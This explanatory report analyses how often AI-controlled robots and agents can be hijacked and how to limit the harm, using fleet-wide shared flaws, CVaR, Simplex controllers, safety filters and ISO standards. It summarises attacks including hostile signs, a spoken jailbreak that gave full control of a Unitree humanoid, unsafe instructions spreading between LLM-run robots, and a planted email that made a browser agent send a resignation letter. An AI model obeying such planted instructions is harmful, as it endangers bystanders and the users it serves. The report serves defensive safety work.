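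False alarms are less disruptive if the robot can carry on afterwards. *WAtcher* (2026) tested a monitor that predicts dangerous movements during tasks such as hanging up a mug. When the monitor blocks a movement, the arm backs away briefly instead of abandoning the task. Of 208 blocked movements, 47 would have caused a hazard. The other 161 were false alarms, each of which delayed the task by an average of 1.4 seconds.

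The researchers then made the monitor stricter in two steps. Over 160 trials, the number with a hazard fell from 20 to 13 and then to 9. The first step added about 18 seconds of retreating for each hazardous trial prevented, and the second added about 56, so the time needed to prevent each one was rising steeply. The extra time matters little for an arm on a bench, but a robot in traffic might not be able to back away at all.

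Waiting for a better guardrail can also lead to injuries. Suppose 1,000 hospital robots would prevent ten back injuries a year among nurses. At the rates in the first example, attacks on them would injure someone once every two years. If the hospitals waited six months for a guardrail that halved the attack success rate, nurses would suffer five extra back injuries during the delay. The better guardrail would then prevent one attack injury every four years, so it would take 20 years to prevent as many injuries as the delay caused. But at 100 campaigns per robot per year, attacks would injure 50 people a year, or 25 with the better guardrail. Both figures exceed the ten back injuries prevented, so the hospitals shouldn't use the robots in either case.

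### Attackers choose the time and place

The formula multiplies averages, which is correct only if the factors are independent. They usually aren't, because an attacker can choose where to strike.

Suppose the delivery robot's route has 100 equal stretches. On 99 of them, a hijacked robot that leaves the pavement has a 0.1% chance of injuring someone. On the last, beside a busy junction, the chance is 50%. The average, about 0.6%, is the right figure for a fault that is equally likely on any stretch. If an attacker waits to hijack the robot at the junction, the chance is 50%, more than 80 times as high.

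*Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction. Ordinary risk weights each outcome by its probability, while a common measure for adversaries considers only the worst outcome, regardless of its probability. The right measure for a robot is probably between the two, because some attackers only want to annoy people, like those who chased pets with robot vacuums, and others won't know which stretch of the route is the most dangerous.

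The number of campaigns also depends on the success rate. If someone posts a sign that always works, *s* rises from 5% to 100%, and copycats might raise *N* from 1 to 100. Hazards then become 2,000 times as frequent. A robot known to be hard to fool may attract fewer attackers, so a good guardrail could prevent more injuries than the attack success rate implies. *Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk* (2018) argues that defenders can't assess an attack's chance of success without considering how each side responds to the other. The formula also treats each robot separately, which is wrong if one attack works on the whole fleet.

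A developer can allow for some of this by doing the calculation twice, once with averages and once for the most dangerous place on the route, using a low and a high value of *N* each time. If the robot meets its target even in the worst case, the uncertainty about attackers doesn't matter much. If it fails only at the junction, changing the route may be the best defense. Avoiding that stretch lowers the highest chance of injury after a hijack from 50% to 0.1%, a 500-fold reduction, while the strongest guardrail in Wang and colleagues' test reduced hazards about eightfold.

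## What if one attack works on every robot at once?

An attack that hijacks one robot may work on every robot with the same software. The average number of hijacked robots can be the same as if each robot failed independently, but the worst case is far larger. Security researchers have found several such flaws and have mostly demonstrated them on a few of their own robots.

### The same average, a different worst case

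Suppose a company runs 10,000 delivery robots, and an attacker has a 1% chance of hijacking each one in a given year. If the hijackings are independent, an average of 100 robots will be hijacked each year, with a standard deviation of about 10. The number will be between 70 and 130 in nearly every year, so the company can plan for it.

Now suppose the 1% is the yearly chance that someone finds and uses a flaw that all 10,000 robots share. In 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the other year the attacker compromises the whole fleet. The average is still 100 robots a year. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several machines or protections at once.

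A good safety record does little to rule out a flaw shared by every robot. A fleet with such a flaw has a 90% chance of going ten years without a hijack, whereas robots that failed independently at this rate would almost certainly have at least one.

An attack success rate and the injury calculation in the previous section both describe one robot at a time, so they don't settle the question. A hostile sign that works on one robot will probably work on every other robot with the same model and settings.

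### What the robots have in common

Robots in a fleet often share an AI model, a channel for software updates and a cloud service. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI agents, distinguishes three ways losses can accumulate. Many customers may depend on one supplier, separate systems may react badly to the same outside event, or the systems may harm one another. A robot fleet can have all three problems. Its cloud service could send false commands, a single sign could fool every copy of its model, and one infected robot could infect others.

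Competing companies can share a weakness too. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that many AI agents will run on a small number of similar models, because few developers can afford to build the most advanced ones.

Some shared faults can cause failures without an attacker. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites, as Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*.

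### Flaws in ordinary software

The best-documented shared flaws are in robots from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer. Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a set called UniPwn in September 2025. The flaws affected two robot dogs and two humanoids, and let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control of the robot's computer, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The official vulnerability record, NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), attributes the presence of the same flaws in several models to shared firmware, the software built into the robots.

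Makris and Finisterre also worked with Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues on a 2025 paper about Unitree's G1 humanoid. They found that the robots all used the same secret keys, so anyone who extracted the keys from one robot had them for the rest. They still rated the G1's security design as the most mature they had seen in a commercial robot.

In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, another way to take over a G1 from Bluetooth range. Each robot had its own key this time, but Unitree's cloud service would unlock it for any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot, as Paganini (2026) explains in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*. Laflamme warned that an intruder could switch off the robot's collision detection.

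Unitree added the ownership check by early August, which protected every robot at once. Fixing the flaws inside the robots took longer. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Unitree released new firmware on 1 September that should block the attack, though Laflamme had not checked it. The Shark vacuum flaw described earlier was also in the cloud, and SharkNinja fixed it without owners having to install anything. Before the fix, the researcher had seen about 674,000 vacuums in one cloud region send replies linked to the command feature, although he took control of only one.

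A shared cloud service can therefore spread a repair as quickly as an attack, but it can't fix every flaw. According to heise's *39C3*, Unitree told researchers that it could fix one radio flaw in the G1 only in the next generation of hardware. The researchers put G1 sales at more than 50,000. The update channel can also be vulnerable. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) describes a flaw that let outsiders alter firmware updates that the robots would then accept as genuine. The flaw appeared to affect all of Unitree's products as of February 2026, though an attacker would also have to deliver the altered update.

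None of these attacks requires fooling an AI model, so a company that reported a 0% success rate for hostile signs could still lose its whole fleet to one of them. A guardrail on the same computer wouldn't stop them, because an intruder with full control could switch it off.

### Weaknesses in a shared AI model

A hostile sign that works on one delivery robot may work on every robot in a fleet of 10,000, but the attacker has to put a copy in front of each one, which limits how many robots one person can hijack quickly. That limit disappears if the robots all read text from a common source, such as delivery notes or a shared map, because one planted sentence could reach the whole fleet.

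An attacker can also use the AI model as a way into the robot's ordinary software. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a December 2025 talk, Qu, Xu and Xiao described how a single spoken or written sentence jailbroke the language model on a Unitree humanoid and gave them full control of its computer. Combined with a flaw in the cloud service, this let them take over any Unitree G1 connected to the internet. A test that counted only unsafe movements would have missed the jailbreak's most serious consequence.

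### Robots that attack other robots

Both UniPwn and UniBLEed could spread without further help from the attacker, because a hijacked robot can use its own Bluetooth to attack the next one. Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far such an attack would spread in practice.

How far an attack spreads depends on *R*, the average number of other robots that each hijacked robot hijacks. If *R* is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one robot reaches an average of 1/(1 − *R*) robots, including the first, which is two if *R* is 0.5 and ten if *R* is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the outbreak can keep growing until no robots are left to hijack. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* finds the same threshold for software agents that share login credentials. An attack that spreads by Bluetooth could have an *R* near zero in private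 homes, where robots rarely come within range of each other, and well above 1 in a warehouse with dozens of them.

Unsafe instructions can also spread through conversation between robots. In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of robots whose language models coordinate by messaging each other. The attacker spoke to only one robot. The unsafe actions included leaving a patrol zone, using a camera in a private part of a hospital and mishandling dangerous cargo.

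Messages forwarded by other robots triggered 512 of the 832 unsafe events (61.5%), and the first robot triggered the other 320 directly. About one in ten events came after the instruction had passed through at least five steps. GPT-5.1, now an older model, scored 100 out of 100 on a security test of a single robot but still spread unsafe actions to its teammates. One likely reason is that a robot is more likely to act on a message from a teammate than on one from an unknown sender.

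The robots had safety rules in their standing instructions but no separate guardrail, so the results aren't residual attack success rates. But they suggest that testing robots one at a time can miss much of the risk to a team. A developer could test the team by giving one robot unsafe instructions and counting how many others act on them.

### Limits that tighten as deaths rise

Regulators of chemical plants and other hazardous sites have long had to judge accidents that are rare but could kill many people. One of their tools is the F-N curve, a graph of how often (*F*) accidents kill *N* or more people. The regulator draws a limit on the same graph, usually of the form:

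*F*(*N*) ≤ *C* / *N*^*a*

Here *C* sets the overall strictness and *a* determines how fast the limit tightens as the number of deaths rises. An accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times as rare if *a* is 1, and a hundred times as rare if *a* is 2. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites have used an *a* of 2, allowing at most one accident in 100,000 years that kills ten or more people and one in 10 million years that kills 100 or more. Britain's Health and Safety Executive regards an accident that kills 50 or more as intolerable if it is likely more than once in 5,000 years. These limits apply in addition to those on each individual's risk of death.

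Suppose one hijacked robot in every 100 kills someone. Both versions of the 10,000-robot fleet then cause an average of one death a year. If the robots fail independently, the deaths come one at a time, but if they all share the same flaw, a single attack kills about 100 people once a century. That is 50 times as often as the British limit allows and 100,000 times as often as the Dutch one allows. Both limits were meant for industrial sites, so a regulator would first have to decide whether 100 deaths in 30 cities on the same afternoon count as one accident.

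Many people object to the stricter kind of limit because they think each death should count equally. A company that can afford to prevent either one expected death a year from ordinary collisions or half an expected death a year from mass hijackings would let more people die, on average, by choosing the second. Supporters reply that a mass accident does extra damage, for example by overwhelming hospitals or turning the public against robots that prevent injuries.

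The objection is convincing about the deaths themselves, and a company can add the harm from overwhelmed hospitals directly to its estimate. A better reason for caution is that the estimate for a mass hijacking could easily be wrong. The company will find out within months if independent hijacks are ten times as common as expected, but if a shared flaw is ten times as likely as expected, it may not find out until attackers hijack the fleet.

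### The average of the worst cases

In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017), Majumdar and Pavone imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit money to cover any damage. A deposit equal to the average damage would often be too small, and one equal to the worst possible damage could make robots unaffordable. They propose six conditions that a sensible rule for setting the deposit should meet.

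Two of the conditions are especially relevant to fleets. The deposit for two robots together should be no more than the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other does badly. But if their losses always rise and fall together, the deposit should equal the sum, because owning both doesn't spread the risk.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) meets all six. It builds on a simpler measure, value at risk (VaR). For a chosen probability *α*, VaR is the smallest loss that the owner has at most an *α* chance of exceeding. CVaR is the average loss in the worst *α* of cases:

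CVaR_*α* = (1/*α*) ∫₀^*α* VaR_*τ* d*τ*

For the fleet with a fully shared flaw, the worst 5% of years are the 1% when the attacker hijacks all 10,000 robots and another 4% when nothing happens. The average over those years is (0.01 × 10,000 + 0.04 × 0) / 0.05, or 2,000 robots. The table also includes a fleet in which a tenth of the risk is shared. That fleet has a 0.1% chance of losing every robot, and independent failures make up the rest of the risk.

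| Hijacked robots per year | Independent | A tenth of the risk shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VaR, 5% | 117 | 106 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 121 | 310 | 2,000 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 127 | 1,100 | 10,000 |

VaR falls as more of the risk is shared, so a company that relied on it would choose the most dangerous fleet. VaR ignores how bad the losses are beyond the cutoff, which is Majumdar and Pavone's main objection to it. They note that international banking regulators moved from VaR to CVaR in 2014. CVaR, by contrast, rises steeply even when only a tenth of the risk is shared.

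The fully shared fleet also illustrates the condition about losses that rise and fall together. A single robot with a 1% chance of being hijacked has a 5% CVaR of 0.2 robots. Multiplying that by 10,000 gives 2,000, which is also the CVaR of the whole fleet, so the fleet's size provides no protection. If the robots failed independently, the fleet's CVaR would be 94% lower.

Majumdar and Pavone make a good case against VaR, but a weaker one for CVaR in particular. The ordinary average and the worst case also meet all six conditions, and someone still has to choose *α*. A bad estimate of the chance of a shared flaw also makes CVaR wrong. If the company assumes 0.1% when the truth is 1%, it will calculate a 5% CVaR of 200 robots instead of 2,000.

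### Limiting how many robots one attack can reach

A company can make a mass hijacking less likely or less harmful even if it can't lower the attack success rate on each robot. One way is to divide the fleet. Suppose the company splits it into ten groups of 1,000 robots with different models, keys and cloud services, and each group has an independent 1% chance of being taken over in a year. The average number of hijacked robots stays at 100 a year. The chance of at least one takeover rises from 1% to almost 10%, but the average number of robots hijacked in the worst 1% of years falls from 10,000 to about 1,440.

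That calculation assumes that different models have different weaknesses, which is only partly true. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) describes a printed pattern developed on one vision-language-action model and tested on others in simulation. The pattern cut average task success from 98% to 6% on a closely related model, and from 97% to 44% on four separately tuned versions. Transfer to a model from a different family was harder.

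In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed a single pattern against two differently built models at once. On a ball with a 3 cm radius, the pattern cut the models' average task success by 31% to 40%. An attacker who can practice on every model in a fleet may therefore find one object that works on all of them. The pattern made robots fail at their tasks rather than perform actions the attacker chose, so this result doesn't show that a hijack would transfer as easily.

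Independently written programs can also share failures. In a classic experiment by Knight and Leveson, recounted in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), such programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would by chance. Other researchers recently repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI and again found many shared failures. Better models may make the problem worse. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two strong models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company.

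A company that uses several models should run the same attacks on all of them and measure how many work on more than one. If 1% of attacks work on each of two models and the weaknesses are independent, only 0.01% work on both. If half the attacks that work on one also work on the other, 0.5% work on both, which is 50 times as many.

Staged rollout limits the damage from a bad update. The company might send each new version to 100 robots, wait two weeks, and then send it to 1,000 before the rest. This works well for faults that show up quickly, but a patient attacker can wait to exploit a flaw until every robot has it. An attacker who controls the update channel can skip the stages. Waiting is also risky when the update fixes a flaw that attackers already know about, so urgent security fixes need a faster schedule.

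The company or a regulator could also cap the number of robots that depend on any one model or cloud service. In the earlier example, a cap of 1,000 would reduce the deaths from a mass hijacking from about 100 to 10, and the Dutch guideline allows accidents that kill 10 people to happen 100 times as often as accidents that kill 100. The cap would have to count competitors' robots that use the same model or service. It would also delay the benefits of the extra robots, so it makes most sense for a new model and could rise as evidence accumulates.

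A fast remote stop can limit the harm after an attack has begun. Suppose each hijacked robot injures someone once every 100 hours. If an attacker controls all 10,000 robots, about 100 people are injured every hour, so stopping the robots after six minutes leaves about ten people injured, compared with about 1,000 after ten hours. A remote stop helps much less if the attacker makes every robot do something dangerous in the first few seconds. It also has to work when the attacker controls the robot's main computer, so it needs hardware outside that computer.

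Attackers can target a remote stop, just as they can target the emergency stops discussed earlier. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a flaw in the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use. The flaw lets anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi send an emergency stop without logging in. Another flaw lets an attacker on the network lock out the real operator, who then can't take back control.

Stopping a whole fleet can be dangerous even without an attacker. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan stopped at the same time (Spooky, 2026, *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously*). Some passengers spent up to 90 minutes inside, and some were afraid to get out into heavy traffic. The cause was still unknown in early April. A company could reduce this danger by requiring separate authorization to stop the vehicles in each district, and by having vehicles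 pull over where they can, but both precautions would slow the stop during a real attack.

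## Can limits outside the AI model make a successful attack tolerable?

Limits outside the AI model can make a successful attack tolerable if the robot can stop safely and the worst it could do is hit or crush someone. A speed limiter that the model can't change works as well after a hijack as before. But limits on speed and force don't prevent a robot from holding a knife or unlocking a front door.

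### Assuming that the model obeys the attacker

Li and colleagues describe research in which text jailbreaks could make common vision-language-action models produce any action in their range, and the effects often lasted for many more steps. An engineer therefore has to assume that the attacker can request any movement the motors allow, rather than plan for a few typical hijacks.

Chepuri and Srivastava made this assumption when they designed AuthGuard-R, the mission-checking defense described earlier. Their attacker fully controls the planner, and the software outside the planner treats every planner output as a proposal it can reject.

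Reichwein (2026), in *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer*, compares a picking robot that succeeds 97% of the time and never crushes a hand with one that succeeds 99.9% of the time but occasionally does something irreversible. He argues that only the first is fit to ship, and that "The layer that refuses must not interpret." If the part that blocks movements uses a model to decide whether they are acceptable, an attacker may be able to manipulate that model too.

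Reichwein runs a business in this field, so he has an interest in the argument, but his rule is a good one for the last line of defense. It is too strict to apply to every layer, because a fixed limit is the same for a knife as for a spoon.

### Limits on speed and space

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the finished installation. The safety functions in the current edition of Part 1 (ISO, 2025) include emergency and protective stops, speed monitoring, and limits on stopping distance and on the space in which the robot may move. Another function, monitored standstill, checks that a robot stays still when it should.

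*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the new edition with the 2011 edition. Most robots need safety functions at performance level d or SIL 2. The requirement drops to level b or SIL 1 for small robots, whose arms weigh no more than 10 kg, push with no more than 50 newtons and move no faster than 250 mm per second.

A speed limiter rated SIL 2 must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Suppose every attack succeeds and the hijacked model constantly commands the robot to exceed the speed limit. The robot can do so only when the limiter fails, which should happen less than once in 114 years of continuous operation. If an attacker controlled 10,000 such robots for a whole day, the expected number of limiter failures would be at most 0.24. Even a 100% attack success rate would therefore be tolerable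 for this one hazard.

That calculation fails if the attacker can reach the limiter. The 2011 edition had no cybersecurity requirements, but the new one requires robot manufacturers and installers to assess cyber threats. If a threat could make the robot unsafe, they must secure its communications, check who is logging in, and protect the safety settings against unauthorized changes.

These measures would do little against a hostile sign, but they should stop a hijacked planner from raising its own speed limit, as long as the planner doesn't have permission to change safety settings.

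The American version, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, came out on 29 October 2025. It adopts both parts of the ISO standard and adds a third for companies that use the robots. ANSI describes cyber threats as part of the overall safety risk.

ISO 10218 applies only to workplaces that exclude the public. Part 1 also doesn't cover household products, medical robots or service robots that deal with the public, so the maker of a delivery robot could copy the standard's safety functions but couldn't claim that the robot complies.

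The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". A company can validate only a particular application, meaning the robot together with its tool, workpiece and task, as safe for work beside people. An attacker who changes a general-purpose robot's task therefore creates an application that nobody has validated.

### How hard a robot may bump into someone

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, limits the force and pressure of contact between a robot and a person. ISO has moved most of it into Part 2 of the new ISO 10218. The limits cover 29 parts of the body and are meant to keep contact below the pain threshold. According to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016), the limits draw on tests with 100 people at the University of Mainz. They are stricter for clamping than for a bump, because a trapped hand can't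 recoil.

Engineers can convert a force limit into a speed limit. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) explains the method, which treats the body part as a spring of stiffness *k*. If the force may not exceed *f*, the body part may absorb at most this much energy:

*E* = *f*² / (2*k*)

The method assumes that all the energy of the collision goes into the body part. If *m* is the effective mass of the robot and *h* that of the body part, the highest permitted speed is:

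*v* = *f* / √(*μk*), where *μ* = *mh* / (*m* + *h*)

The gripper maker Robotiq gives 140 newtons as the force limit for ISO/TS 15066. Under that limit, a robot arm with an effective mass of 4 kg has a speed limit of about 0.7 meters per second if it could hit a hand with an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimeter. A separate safety controller can enforce this speed limit regardless of the AI model's commands.

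*Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* found that contact can hurt even below these limits. People reached the most pain they could bear at levels above the limits, and even then very few had minor bruises, so the limits seem adequate for preventing injury from blunt contact. They are less reassuring for home robots, because ISO 10218 assumes that everyone near the robot is a working adult, not a toddler or a frail grandparent.

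### A simple controller that takes over

A speed limit is not enough for some machines, since a driverless car at a legal speed can still steer into a wall. The Simplex design deals with this by pairing the AI with a much simpler controller. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car with two sets of controls. The AI drives until a monitor detects that the vehicle is about to become unsafe, and then the simple controller takes over.

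Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the simple controller. They can then replace the AI model, or assume that someone has hijacked it, without redoing that work.

The hardest part is deciding when to switch. If the monitor waits too long, the simple controller can't prevent the crash, and if it switches too early, the AI hardly gets to drive. One method calculates everywhere the vehicle could be over the next few moments and compares this with where other vehicles could be. The 2022 paper's version assumes that the other vehicle keeps the same speed and direction throughout, so the result could be wrong if its driver brakes suddenly.

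Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012), in *S3A*, adapted Simplex to protect against attackers. They put the simple controller and the switch on separate hardware, so that an intruder with full control of the main computer couldn't override them. Their prototype, which balanced an inverted pendulum, also timed the control program, because malicious code changes how long a program takes to run. It could detect differences as small as 0.6 microseconds.

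The timing alarm wouldn't detect a hostile sign, because the sign doesn't change the robot's code. The switch would still work, since it also responds to what the machine is physically doing, whatever the cause.

Mohan and colleagues assumed that engineers rarely update the system and never do so remotely. Many commercial robots receive updates over the internet. If the safety controller accepts updates through the same channel as the AI model, an attacker who takes over that channel can replace both. A manufacturer could avoid this by requiring a technician to update the safety controller in person.

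### Filters that correct each movement

A safety filter changes a dangerous movement as little as possible instead of handing control to another system. The usual kind, a control barrier function, uses a number *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. For example, *h* could be the distance to the nearest person minus half a meter. The filter then chooses the movement closest to the one the AI model proposed, subject to this condition:

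d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The constant *α* sets how cautious the filter is. If *α* is 1 per second, a robot 2.5 meters from a person may approach at up to 2 meters per second. At 0.6 meters it may approach at only 0.1 meters per second, and at 0.5 meters it may not move any closer.

*LIBERO-Safety* (2026) describes a filter for a vision-language-action model. The model predicts several movements at once, and the filter corrects the whole sequence. In a test on a real robot, the filter steered the arm around a bottle and the robot still completed its task.

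A filter protects only against the danger that *h* measures, and only if the measurements are right. If an AI vision model supplies the person's position, an attacker may be able to fool the planner and the filter with the same object. A separate laser scanner would avoid that. Some filters also include a slack term, which lets the robot exceed the limit at a penalty, so the limit isn't absolute.

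Other dangers, such as spills, are hard to express as a distance. In an example from *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a filter stopped a robot from spilling a bag's contents but also stopped it from lifting the bag. This kind of filter relies on a learned model of the scene, so it is more exposed to AI errors than a filter that reads a scanner.

### When protections multiply

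Suppose a delivery robot's planner obeys 10% of hostile signs and its guardrail misses 10% of them. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that only 1% get through. The correct calculation is:

share that gets through = share the planner obeys × share of *those* signs that the guardrail misses

Suppose 10% of signs fool the planner and the guardrail misses 10% of all signs. If the guardrail misses 10% of the signs that fool the planner, 1% of all signs get past both. If it misses half of them, 5% get past both. If the planner and guardrail fail on exactly the same signs, 10% get past both, and the guardrail provides no extra protection.

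In layers-of-protection analysis, chemical engineers estimate how often something goes wrong, then multiply by each protective layer's chance of failing. A layer counts only if it works regardless of what started the problem and whether the other layers have failed, so two alarms that read the same sensor count as one layer.

Under this rule, the planner's own training gets no credit, because assuming a hijack means assuming the attack has already overcome that training. A guardrail built on a similar language model that reads the same text shouldn't get full credit either, because the wording that fooled the planner may also fool the guardrail. Huang and colleagues describe a design in which separate language models plan, check for safety and judge the result, and they write that this separation reduces correlated errors. It may, but the errors could still be far from independent.

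A developer can measure this by collecting the attacks that hijack the planner and calculating the share that the guardrail misses. Only that share belongs in the multiplication, and it needs to come from an adaptive test.

A laser scanner is much more likely to fail independently of the planner because it doesn't read signs. If 10% of signs hijack the planner and the scanner fails once in 1,000 times, a combined rate of one in 10,000 is plausible. That figure is too low if the scanner and planner share a computer that the attacker can take over, or if the attacker waits where a parked van blocks the scanner's view.

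Google DeepMind compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. An attacker can search for a place where the holes line up, whereas in an accident they line up by chance.

### Harm from a slow, gentle robot

The contact limits in ISO/TS 15066 assume a blunt surface of at least 1 square centimeter. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) explains that the permitted speed falls in proportion to the contact area. If a robot could safely touch someone at 0.7 meters per second with a surface of 1 square centimeter, a blade that touched a hundredth of that area could move at no more than 7 millimeters per second, which would be too slow for most useful work.

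Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots told a safety conference in 2016 that a force-limited robot handling a knife was not an acceptable collaborative application and needed guarding.

Researchers know less about injuries from sharp objects than from blunt ones. In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) dropped sharp metal shapes onto pig claws and chicken drumsticks in 468 experiments to find which combinations of weight and speed cause injury. Their data could help a factory that knows which tool its robot will hold. A household robot is harder to make safe, because an attacker may get it to pick up a kitchen knife after the manufacturer has set its speed limit for an empty hand.

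Other harms don't require the robot to touch anyone. A cleaning robot could pour two products that react dangerously into the same bucket, using the same movements it uses to pour water. A robot could unlock a door at night and let in someone who might injure the people inside. A care robot can also cause harm by standing still when it should bring medicine or call for help after a fall, and limits on speed and force don't prevent that.

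Chepuri and Srivastava tested this gap with 11 actions that were physically safe but outside the robot's mission. A gate that checked only physical safety allowed all 11. Adding their authorization gate blocked all 11 and still allowed all seven legitimate actions. The researchers deliberately chose actions that were physically safe, so the result doesn't show how common such attacks would be.

Authorization could prevent some of the harms above. In AuthGuard-R, text the camera reads can describe the surroundings but can't change the destination, and the signed mission could leave out knives and chemicals. However, the gate relies on the vision system to identify what the robot is holding, so it will approve a knife that the system mistakes for a spoon.

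Changing the surroundings is often more reliable. The owner can lock chemicals in a cupboard that the robot can't open, and use a door lock that needs a person's code at night. A hospital can set a timer that alerts a nurse if medicine hasn't arrived by 14:30. But these measures make the robot less useful. A robot kept away from knives, for example, can't do much cooking.

### Machines that can't simply stop

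*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that the simple backup controller typically just stops the machine. That works for a fixed arm, but a humanoid has to keep its balance, a drone has to land somewhere and a car has to get out of traffic, so the backup controller for these machines isn't simple.

One solution is to make sure the machine can always return to safety. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes designs in which a backup controller continuously computes a safe response, and the machine can return to the latest safe path at any time. A drone could accept a movement chosen by its AI model only if it could still reach a clear landing spot afterwards. This would rule out some useful flights, such as those over large crowds, and it works only if the drone knows where it is and the landing spot stays clear.

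No published ISO standard covers industrial robots that have to balance. ISO received a proposal for one, ISO 25785-1, because its existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks didn't address these robots. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. ISO lists the document as a committee draft under consultation.

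The draft covers robots that "could become unstable in the absence of power", but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It doesn't cover the hazards of carrying dangerous loads such as acids or molten metal. ISO's summary doesn't mention cybersecurity. On 2 December, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reported that China is also consulting on compulsory standards for humanoids, including one on mechanical safety.

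Until a standard exists, a company can keep people out of the whole area into which a humanoid could fall. That is practical in a fenced part of a factory but not in a kitchen.

### Which robots could tolerate a high attack success rate?

The table assumes a complete hijack, as in the worst-case check described earlier, and lists the harm that the independent limits still allow. Its answers are based only on injuries. A vacuum cleaner that an attacker uses to spy on its owner may be unacceptable for other reasons.

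| Deployment | Harm still possible after a hijack | Could a high rate be tolerable? |
|---|---|---|
| Arm with a blunt gripper in a fenced cell that stops when the gate opens | Damaged goods | Yes |
| Small robot vacuum cleaner | Someone trips over it | Yes |
| Slow warehouse cart with a certified scanner and harmless loads | A blocked exit | Probably, if staff can push it aside |
| Hospital robot that carries medicine | Wrong or late medicine | Only with a separate check on each delivery |
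| Humanoid in a home | Falls on someone, misuses a knife, opens a door, withholds help | No |
| Driverless taxi | Fatal crash | No |

For the last two, the Simplex design and safety filters can still prevent many injuries, but the developer also needs evidence that attacks rarely succeed.

A robot's place in the table depends on its job as well as its design. If a company replaces the arm's blunt gripper with a blade and removes the fence, a high attack success rate is no longer acceptable, even though the AI model is the same.

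## How do AI laboratories, robot makers and self-driving companies decide?

AI laboratories mostly justify a release by showing that the new model resists attacks better than earlier ones, and they often limit who may use it or for what. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, checks each new version against twelve criteria, some of which compare its cars with human drivers. None of these companies seems to have published an attack success rate above which it would refuse to deploy.

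### Laboratories publish rates but no pass mark

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's models read pages, click and type for the user. In 2025, Anthropic moved it from a research preview to a beta for all subscribers to its Max plan. An adaptive attacker succeeded in 7.6% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 with the preview's original safeguards, and in 1.4% with improved safeguards. Anthropic wrote that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk", but said the improvements had informed its decision to widen access.

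It didn't explain why 1.4% was low enough, or whether it would have gone ahead at 3%. A lower rate doesn't guarantee fewer successful attacks. The new safeguards cut the rate about fivefold, so if the beta had more than five times as many users and each faced as many attacks as before, the total number of successes would rise. Successful attacks on a robot could also increase if a company improved its guardrail but then put the robot on ten times as many streets.

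OpenAI's reasoning depends on finding and fixing attacks quickly. In December 2025 it updated the agent in its ChatGPT Atlas browser after finding a new class of attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and describes it as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". To find such attacks, the company had trained an AI attacker that could test each one on a simulated copy of the agent and read the agent's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. In one attack, a planted email caused the agent to send the user's boss a resignation letter instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for.

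OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users. It reported no attack success rate from before or after the training. It argues that it can find attacks before outsiders do and fix them quickly. That approach is reasonable for a browser but less reassuring for a robot, which could injure someone before a fix arrives.

OpenAI also advises users to stay logged out of websites where possible, check the agent's confirmation requests carefully and give it narrow instructions. VentureBeat quotes Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", criticizing similar advice about Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product. He thinks it's unfair to tell people who aren't programmers to watch for suspicious actions. The advice is even harder to adapt to a delivery robot, because the pedestrians it passes can't review its plans.

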